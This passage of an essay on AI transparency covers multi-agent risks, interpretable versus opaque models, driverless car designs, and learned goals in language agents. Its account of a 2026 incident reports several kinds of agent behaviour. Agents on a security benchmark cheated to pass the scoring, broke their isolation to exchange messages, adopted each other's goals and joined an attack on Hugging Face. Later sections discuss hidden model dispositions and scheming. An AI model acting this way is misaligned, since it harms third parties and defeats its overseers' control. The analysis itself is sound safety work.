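Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such problems to become more common as AI agents deal with one another, and distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that pull over to opposite sides of a narrow road to make room for an ambulance. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as Calvano's pricing programs did.

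They also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. One is "destabilising dynamics", such as the feedback loop between the two booksellers. Another is "emergent agency", in which harmless systems together have abilities or goals that none has alone. Others include private information, competitive pressure, and networks in which a small change to a few agents alters what the whole group does. Their case studies include coordination failures in driving, and falsehoods and bias that spread as AI systems pass information along. They mainly object that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

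In July 2026, OpenAI got an unplanned demonstration of this problem after launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what happened.

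Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as instructed. Some found a place to leave each other messages. By 13 July, five days later, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving their tasks.

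The group was much more organised than a collection of separate agents. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents risked their own chances by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, but concedes that this is hard to know without further experiments.

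Much of the agents' effort was based on the mistaken belief that the test would check how they had found an answer. Many kept working for days to get around this check after they already had the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The incident isn't a clean example of system-level opacity, because each agent was a large language model, and nobody understood those either. OpenAI traces the behaviour to four tendencies: cheating to get rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that cheating had become more common, and had been rewarded, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Someone who had known all this about a single agent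 might have expected trouble from a thousand of them. The incident does support the complaint by Hammond and colleagues about testing in isolation, since an agent that adopts other agents' goals looks harmless when tested alone.

### Readable messages that people didn't understand in time

The agents wrote to each other in words, and METR's investigators could also read their chains of thought. This is more or less what advocates of passing information in natural language ask for, but it didn't prevent the attack.

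One reason is the amount of text. About 63,000 of the items were ordinary messages, and at 30 seconds each, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read them. The messages were full of names and abbreviations the agents had invented, and METR found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. That context was in the agents' transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts.

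Some OpenAI staff did see the agents communicating before the attack ended. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June also led staff to the agents' message board, and that they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or how much the communication mattered. OpenAI didn't link the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The people who saw the early messages could read them, but apparently no one worked out what they meant for the system as a whole.

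The text was far more useful after the incident. Investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, reconstruct who had assigned work to whom, and see why agents joined the attack. This would have been much harder if the agents had exchanged lists of numbers. OpenAI also searched old chains of thought with software and found that unauthorised communication had been increasing during training, but it had first improved the software using lessons from the incident.

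If people can't read fast enough, AI systems can read for them, but this adds another component that people don't understand. METR relied heavily on this approach, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The model's analyses ran to well over a thousand pages, contained errors that the investigators missed for some time, and were often written from the point of view of the agents it was examining. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out.

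### What contracts and limits can do

Engineers who build large systems usually don't try to understand every combination of parts. They give each part a contract, a promise about what it will do as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. They can then check each part against its own contract and combine the promises, which is called compositional verification. For the booksellers, the argument might be:

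- seller A's price never exceeds $500
- seller B's price never exceeds 1.270589 times seller A's price
- therefore, seller B's price never exceeds about $635

Nobody needs to see both programs to reach this conclusion. The amount of checking grows with the number of parts rather than the number of their combinations, so the method can work for systems too large to analyse whole.

However, when two parts' promises depend on each other, at least one part needs a limit that doesn't depend on the other, such as a maximum price. Seller A's program kept its price just below seller B's, and seller B's kept its price 27% above seller A's. Both sellers could have promised to do exactly that, and they would have kept their promises as prices rose to $23 million.

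A contract can also guarantee a limit without showing how the system will behave within it. If seller A's price had a maximum of $500, the two prices would still climb to $500 for seller A and $635 for seller B, and stay there. A reader of the proof would know that the prices can't become absurd, but might not expect both books to be permanently overpriced.

The premium-rate call shows another difficulty. The father wants a contract that his phone never connects to the blocked number, but the blocking feature can't fulfil it alone, because the forwarding feature makes the final connection. Somebody has to notice this before they can divide the responsibility between the two features. The obstacle is more basic for AI agents, because even when people can write down a contract, such as "never adopt a goal from another agent's message", nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will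 keep it.

Limits on interaction don't require anyone to understand the parts. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading restarted. The safeguard didn't depend on anyone knowing why prices were falling. American exchanges later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Other limits restrict the information available to the parts. For example, a pricing program without access to its rival's last price can't retaliate against a price cut, but it also can't match a genuine discount.

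Such limits work well when a brief stop does little harm and a simple measurement, such as a price, shows when to stop. They are harder to apply to agents, which, unlike a pricing rule, can look for ways around them. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be isolated from each other but found ways to communicate. A limit on capable agents therefore has to hold even when they are working against it, which is a good reason to keep the software that enforces it small and simple enough to verify, even if nobody can verify the agents.

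OpenAI has responded with more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access, and more computing power for monitors that read chains of thought and can intervene quickly. But it also wants agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes that training them to do so led to the unauthorised communication.

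## What does transparency cost in performance?

Keeping a system's parts separate makes it easier to check but can make it perform worse, as happened with the modular networks that answered questions about photographs. On some other tasks, a model that people can understand does as well as any rival, but on others nobody has built one that performs nearly as well.

### Three rules that matched a commercial product

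Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls this idea a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. On such data, a short list of rules is often as accurate as complex methods.

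Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS found this alternative:

```
if aged 18-20 and male:                        predict arrest
otherwise, if aged 21-23 with 2-3 offences:    predict arrest
otherwise, if more than 3 offences:            predict arrest
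otherwise:                                     predict no arrest
```

On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false alarms. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

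The example is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it, so the three rules matched a model that is secret but may not be complicated. Re-arrest is also hard for anyone to predict, which makes it easy for a simple model to match the best one. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only age and previous convictions did as well.

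*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives a better reason to want readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model, a list of rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent those patients home. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they didn't know what other misleading patterns it had learned.

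Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for some pairs of inputs

A doctor can plot each function, see that asthma lowers the score, and redraw that part. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest of decision trees, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.) Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC, because the asthma patients in the test records had received the extra treatment too. On an accuracy benchmark, the correction would look like a loss of accuracy caused by transparency, although it might save lives.

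### When should a simple, accurate model exist?

Rudin's more general argument starts from the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it, contains all of them:

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

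F is the collection of models under consideration, f* is the best of them, L is the loss, and ε is how much extra loss people will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 21% is in the set.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose every point in a country is within 10 kilometres of a village. Then a circle of that radius around any point contains a village. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the same argument about models. If the Rashomon set includes a big enough ball of similar functions, and simple functions are spread through the whole space, then the ball contains at least one simple function. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that such models exist, but only under assumptions like these.

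Noise is one reason a Rashomon set may be large. Suppose chance reverses a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a share e of cases is then wrong in

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With no noise, a complex model with 2% errors clearly beats a simple one with 7%. If the noise rate ρ is 0.3, their error rates are 30.8% and 32.8%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. Noise also makes complex models more likely to memorise accidental patterns in the data, which pushes people towards simpler kinds of model. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), this shift increases the proportion of good models among those under consideration. As expected, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found in 19 datasets that the share of decision trees and linear models that performed well fell as the models got more complex.

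Data in medicine, lending and criminal justice are noisy and have meaningful columns. By contrast, almost everyone agrees on what a photograph of a stop sign shows, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on many inputs jointly. An extreme case is predicting whether an odd number of ten switches are on. Every switch matters, but a model that adds up functions of one or two switches would learn nothing from the data.

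Even where a simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. The argument gives good reason to search for a readable model of loan defaults, but very little reason to expect a readable language model.

### Have opaque models pulled ahead on tables?

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models appeared. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table with some answers filled in, they predict the missing ones without further training.

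In many comparisons, the most accurate readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) describes. It is an additive model like Caruana's, and it builds each function from many small corrections, one input at a time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared methods on 216 datasets and found that EBMs did best among the readable ones, clearly when predicting a number but only slightly when choosing between two categories.

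EBMs also perform about as well as ordinary boosted trees, which combine hundreds of trees and are much harder to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.9188 for EBMs and 0.9174 for LightGBM, a popular kind of boosted trees. On the 24 real-world datasets alone, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with 0.9094 to EBMs' 0.9080.

Foundation models are another matter. *TabAbax* (2026), a November report on one such model, ranks 99 methods on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark. It gives each an Elo rating, as in chess, from which one can calculate how often one method should beat another:

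expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model | 1,859 | 97% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 71% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | – |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 1,209 | 44% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 19% |

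When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, RealMLP, a neural network tuned separately for each dataset, led the EBM by 277 points. Kumo-Tabular now leads the EBM by 703 points.

An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabAbax* also gives the average share of a method's error that switching to the best method for each dataset would remove. This share is 21% for the EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular, so on a typical dataset LightGBM would have roughly 4% less error than the EBM, and Kumo-Tabular roughly 17% less. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC, a 17% reduction takes an EBM from 0.900 to 0.917. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) warns that such percentages can make tiny gaps look large on datasets that models have nearly solved, where the same reduction would take an AUC from 0.9970 to 0.9975.

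Readable models still come close to boosted trees, but they no longer match the best methods on standard benchmarks. Foundation models lead those benchmarks, though other methods sometimes beat them elsewhere. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports that tuned conventional networks still did best on very large tables and on tests with data from later dates or new groups, such as another hospital. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two large collections of hospital records, 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. But neither those networks nor XGBoost is readable, so these results don't show that a readable model can match the best methods.

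The readability of EBMs is also debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their graphs are often too jagged for a practitioner to compare with what experts know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. Its error was 0.589 for predicting Californian house prices, against 0.462 for an EBM with pairs of inputs, and 66 against 49 for predicting bicycle hire. The 15 smooth shapes are much easier to grasp, but in these two tests they gave about 30% more error.

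One possible compromise is to have an opaque model produce a readable one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a table and returns the functions of an additive model. People can plot these functions, though they can't follow how GAMformer produced them.

### The bitter lesson

The argument that transparency reduces performance more on harder tasks draws heavily on Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the problem into their methods, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later their progress stalls, and a more general method that uses growing computing power overtakes theirs. Sutton concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

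Speech recognition shows how a more transparent design can lose its lead in accuracy. A traditional system had one part that recognised sounds, a dictionary of pronunciations, and a model of which words tend to follow each other. If it got a surname wrong, an engineer could check the dictionary. In 2015, Chan and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University trained a single network, *Listen, Attend and Spell*, to go from sound to letters. It got 10.3% of words wrong even with help from a separate language model, while the best conventional system got 8.0% wrong. Two years later, Chiu and colleagues at Google reported that an improved version got 5.6% wrong on voice searches, while the conventional system, which still used a dictionary, got 6.7% wrong, about a fifth more.

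Machine translation followed a similar course. Phrase-based systems stored a table of phrases with their possible translations, so people could look up where a bad translation came from. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained phrase-based and neural systems to translate from English to Spanish on different amounts of text. The scores measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

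| Words of training text | Phrase-based system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With little data, the more readable, phrase-based system did far better. This is roughly what the bitter lesson predicts, and a small pilot project can therefore lead people to badly underestimate how much performance a readable design will eventually lose. But the figures don't show that the gap keeps growing indefinitely. With a larger language model, the phrase-based system's score on the full data rose to 30.4.

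The lesson is also about knowledge that people put in by hand, which isn't the same as transparency. Sutton names two methods that benefit from more computation, learning and search, and one of his examples of success is the search that beat Kasparov at chess. People understand that search very well. CORELS also uses computation to find its rules, and language models use it to write and revise game-playing programs. The lesson is strong evidence against XCON, with its thousands of handwritten rules, but much weaker evidence against systems that learn something people can read.

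The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning methods depend on human insight too. Image networks, for instance, became practical after people built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. If he's right, people can add some structure without losing the benefits of scale, but it is hard to know which structure will help.

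### Three ways to build a driverless car

Driving is a good test because companies are using very different designs for the same job. A traditional system has one module that turns sensor data into a list of objects, one that predicts where they will go, and one that plans a path. A cyclist may glance over her shoulder before turning. If the list doesn't record where people are looking, the planner can't use the glance, even if the camera captured it clearly. An end-to-end network can learn to use it, but engineers then have no complete list of the information available for planning.

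Such records are useful after a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's recall report traced the second movement to the collision detection subsystem, which had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Engineers could fix that fault, but being able to trace a fault doesn't help the public much if the company isn't open about it. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

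Waymo uses a hybrid design. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines data from cameras, radar and lasers, and another, based on Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. A third component uses their outputs to predict other people's movements and propose a path. The components exchange long lists of learned numbers, and Waymo can train them together. They also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which Waymo uses in simulation and training. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

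Tesla has moved further towards a single network. It said version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with neural networks. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained in 2025 that human judgements are too hard to write down. For example, whether a car should drive through a puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it depends on the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the driver can see. He added that the network can produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space.

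Wayve, a London company, trains end-to-end networks that it wants to put into many manufacturers' cars. Its LINGO-2 (2024) drives while describing its actions in words. Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure the faithfulness of these descriptions, meaning how well they match the model's decisions. An object list that the path checker uses can change what the car does, whereas a caption or on-screen map may have no effect.

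The best published safety evidence is for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for people driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though such crashes are so rare that the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Tesla claimed in late 2025 that people using its supervised software drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, while the American average was about 700,000. That comparison is much weaker because it measures the software together with a person who can take over, and because the roads and cars differ. Wayve has driven test cars in dozens of cities, which is evidence that its network can adapt but doesn't provide a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

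None of this evidence isolates the effect of transparency. Waymo's cars have more kinds of sensor, use detailed maps and operate in chosen areas, and any of these could explain their record. Readable outputs also did not prevent every failure. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The Austin school district reported further cases after an earlier update that was supposed to help.

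Research systems allow cleaner comparisons. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Yihan Hu and colleagues trained modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together. Including the intermediate tasks, whose outputs people can read, improved the planned paths, probably because they gave the network more to learn from. But Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple network given little more than the car's own speed and movements could do about as well on the same test, since most of the recorded driving was straight ahead. So readable outputs can apparently help a driving system learn, but this experiment provides little evidence about difficult traffic.

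### What do scaffolds buy?

Scaffolds might seem to offer both transparency and performance. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test them on puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

On 3 February 2026, a system by the independent developer Johan Land led ARC-AGI-2 with 72.9%. Land built a scaffold around existing language models rather than training his own. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was reported at 84.6%. Google hasn't published everything Deep Think does between receiving a question and answering it. Deep Think may use similar methods internally, where outsiders can't read the steps, so its score can't be treated as the result of a model without a scaffold.

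ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, meaning the text and other data it can draw on at each step. The model was the same in both tests, so the software accounts for the difference of 37 percentage points.

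A good scaffold can therefore improve performance by as much as a better model. That's encouraging for Ought's approach, because adding ordinary software needn't make a system less capable. But neither score measures whether people could follow what Astra was doing. Managing the context may just mean keeping the right information available in a long game. A scaffold that stored its notes in plain English and one that compressed them into unreadable numbers could get the same score. To learn how readability affects performance, researchers would have to run the same model with both kinds of notes, then test whether people reading the English ones could predict its next moves.

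### Four different costs

To make a system transparent, a developer might give up some accuracy, need more training compute, labour or time, or both. Using less of one resource can mean using more of another.

Some readable designs need far more computation than conventional ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that an algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about 100 times as long as an ordinary one. The researchers stopped every method after 300 seconds, so few people would mind the extra time. But a 100-fold increase is prohibitive for a large language model, and sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. Steerling-8B's concept module, by contrast, makes up only 4% of the model's parameters.

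The labour of building transparent systems is easier to overlook. Rudin concedes that readable models can take significant effort, because someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable there and prepare suitable inputs. Concept bottlenecks need labelled concepts, and a driving system with an object list needs people or software to label objects. The labour required is probably falling quickly, because language models can already label concepts and write game-playing programs. But people still have to check the labels and programs, and checking is much harder to automate without adding another opaque model.

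Delay depends partly on the other costs. If the computing power a developer can effectively use grows by a factor of g each year, a design that needs k times as much will reach a given level later by

log k / log g years

Suppose g is 10. A design that needs 10% more computation falls about 15 days behind. One that needs 100 times as much falls two years behind, and one that needs 1,000 times as much, three years. This assumes that extra computation can make up the whole difference. If a design's best possible performance is lower, as an additive model's is on the ten switches, waiting will not close the gap.

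### Does competition make a small cost decisive?

How much a small loss in performance matters depends on the buyer. A hospital that wants to identify high-risk patients may not care whether the AUC is 0.900 or 0.917, especially if doctors can correct the more readable model. A trading firm may lose nearly all its profit if a rival's predictions are slightly better. Buyers of general-purpose AI are somewhere in between. Many can switch to a stronger model within days, but they also care about price, reliability and the systems they already use.

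Fifteen days is unlikely to ruin a large developer, but two years probably would. Small increases in computation also compound. A company that accepts 10% more computation for readable concepts, another 10% for written reasoning and another 10% for separate modules needs about 33% more in total (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Each team can also argue that its own shortcut hardly affects transparency. OpenAI recently adopted loops in GPT-6 Astra but says it limited them to keep the reasoning legible.

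Competition can also discourage transparency even when a readable model is just as accurate. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

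The stronger rule would work best for systems like COMPAS, where a readable alternative exists. It would do nothing about language models, because no readable model performs as well. The milder rule could still help there, since it would force companies to try readable methods, and the results would show how the performance gap changes over time. Either rule needs a careful definition of "readable", or companies will label a few units and claim to have complied. Rudin makes a similar complaint about European data protection law, which she reads as requiring an explanation of a decision without making clear that the explanation must match the model.

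A rule that applies to all competitors removes much of the disadvantage of obeying it, though companies abroad may escape it. Liability instead makes a company pay for failures that transparency could have prevented. Suppose a readable design would cost a company $4 million a year and would prevent a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the failure does $1 billion of damage and the company must pay for all of it, preventing it is worth $10 million a year to the company, more than the design costs. If courts make the company pay only $100 million, preventing the failure is worth $1 million a year, and the company will keep the opaque design. No company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance, so liability is weakest for the worst outcomes. Liability could also discourage transparency, because a readable model can provide evidence that the company knew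 about a fault.

Easier debugging is the one benefit of transparency that developers gain without any change in the law. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved their predictions much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, and their most accurate final models were simple. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because developers can't correct the data between attempts.

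Developers may be able to get some of the same benefit without a transparent design. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers, many of them about finding the parts of an ordinary language model responsible for a behaviour and changing them. Where such methods work, a developer has less commercial reason to build in transparency from the start. The methods may be good enough for faults that users notice and complain about, but they are a poorer substitute when people need to rule out a fault that hasn't appeared yet, and customers rarely pay extra for that.

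## Would a readable design show what the system wants?

The fault people most want to rule out is an aim nobody gave the system. Understanding a system's parts doesn't necessarily reveal its aims, and people can sometimes know its aims without understanding much else about it.

Suppose a chess program searches several moves ahead and scores each position it reaches by

score = 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns

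where the opponent's pieces count as negative. Someone who reads this line can't predict the next move without doing the search, but they know what every move is for. They can also see that the program will abandon a promising attack to win a pawn, unless the search finds a bigger gain. The circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse transformer is the opposite case. People can follow all 12 nodes and still learn nothing about what the whole model tends to bring about.

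The line in the chess program reveals the aim because the search uses it to compare every option. A trained network may not contain such a line. Its effective aim may depend on many learned components, some of which predict outcomes while others favour one outcome over another.

### Red doors and blue doors

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because its designer compared possible caps, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no such search.

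The chess program is an optimiser, and training could turn a network into one if searching helped it to score well. There would then be two objectives:

- training chooses the parameters whose behaviour scores highest on the objective the developers wrote
- the network chooses the behaviour that scores highest on its own learned objective

Training directly tests only a system's behaviour, so the system may learn any objective that produces good behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training is red.

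| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, later | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door, later | 0 | 1 |

Nobody can tell the two objectives apart by watching the agent in training. This is the best argument for a readable design, because someone who could read the network might see whether it detects doors or redness before the agent encounters a blue door.

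Developers could write the search by hand and train a network only to predict the score, much as in AlphaGo. Hubinger and colleagues think this removes some of the problem, because training then rewards accurate predictions and not just useful behaviour. But a predictor trained only on red doors may still give a red vase a high score.

### Goals kept in a text file

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose avoiding learned goals by building AI as language agents. These are scaffolds that repeatedly call a language model and store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory and goals. It records what it observes, uses the language model to pick out relevant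 memories, and has the model write a plan for the day. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking his neighbours for votes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design reduces three problems. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. When researchers rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, the robot learned to flip the brick over. Developers could instead tell a language agent to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its language model would not treat flipping a brick as success.

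The design should also help with goals that fail to carry over to new situations. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in an environment with few keys, then moved it to one with many keys and few chests, where it collected more keys than it could use. A language agent whose file contains the goal of opening chests should stop once it has enough keys. Finally, people can read the file to find out what the agent is trying to do.

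To show how much this might matter, they start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people permanently lose control of advanced AI:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The four numbers are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they gain enough of it to disempower humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents lower the first three. Modest reductions would bring the overall probability down to about 1.9%, and large ones to about 0.05%.

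These reductions largely depend on the same assumption, that the text in the file is an accurate guide to what the agent will do. If there is a 30% chance that this is false and that language agents then offer no benefit, even the optimistic figure becomes

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.05% ≈ 3%

so the estimate depends mostly on how far people can trust the file.

### Does the file decide what the agent does?

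The stored goal affects behaviour, since the scaffold gives it to the language model whenever the model writes a plan. But the model also has dispositions from its training, and these need not appear in the file.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have such dispositions for *AuditBench*. One subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, though its instructions give only its name and supposed developer. Suppose somebody built a language agent on this model and gave it the goal "Write a balanced briefing on gas pipelines". The file would correctly record the user's request, but the briefing could still favour Russia.

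The researchers planted that preference, so their result shows only that a written goal and an unwritten disposition can coexist. Other evidence suggests that dispositions can also arise without anyone intending them. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had written tasks too, but OpenAI found that they tended to adopt goals from one another.

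Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that develops its own goals and slips them into its plans for a Valentine's Day party. They think this is unlikely because the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. That argument is weaker now that developers train models to work as agents. It also doesn't cover a simple bias in the model's outputs, which could occur without the model knowing about the agent or planning to mislead anyone.

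Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply about long-term schemes is better. The model's parameters don't change while the agent runs, so the model would have to store any scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This makes a scheme harder to hide, although people may not understand the text in time, as happened with the Hugging Face attack. They also suggest having an older model check each plan, or letting the agent act only if ten copies of the model agree. An older model might catch an openly dangerous plan, but ten copies would probably share the same bias.

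The subgoals the system actually pursues have to stay readable as well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require practical know-how, and suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for those tasks. Such a module could have the problem the design was meant to avoid. If the plan includes "open the chest" and the scaffold passes this to something like Langosco's agent, the file will contain a sensible subgoal, but the module will collect keys instead.

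A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum post asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, and what happens when the world changes and the language model lacks the concepts to reason about the change. The paper discusses a similar case, in which an agent mining the seabed meets an unknown, intelligent form of life. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that the agent might keep mining, but they think a person might too, and that the agent would probably still give reasons people could read. Yum objects that AI which is easier to align is also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replies that the paper's central claim was only about losing control of AI.

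The file is therefore good evidence of what people asked the agent to do, but weaker evidence of what the language model adds. Finding out what the model adds requires looking inside it or testing how it behaves.

### Looking for a goal in the wiring

When Gao and colleagues announced their sparse transformers in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". Those circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

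Besides size, another difficulty is that Gao and colleagues find circuits for one task at a time. A goal affects many tasks, so the circuit for any one of them might include only some of the parts of the model involved in that goal.

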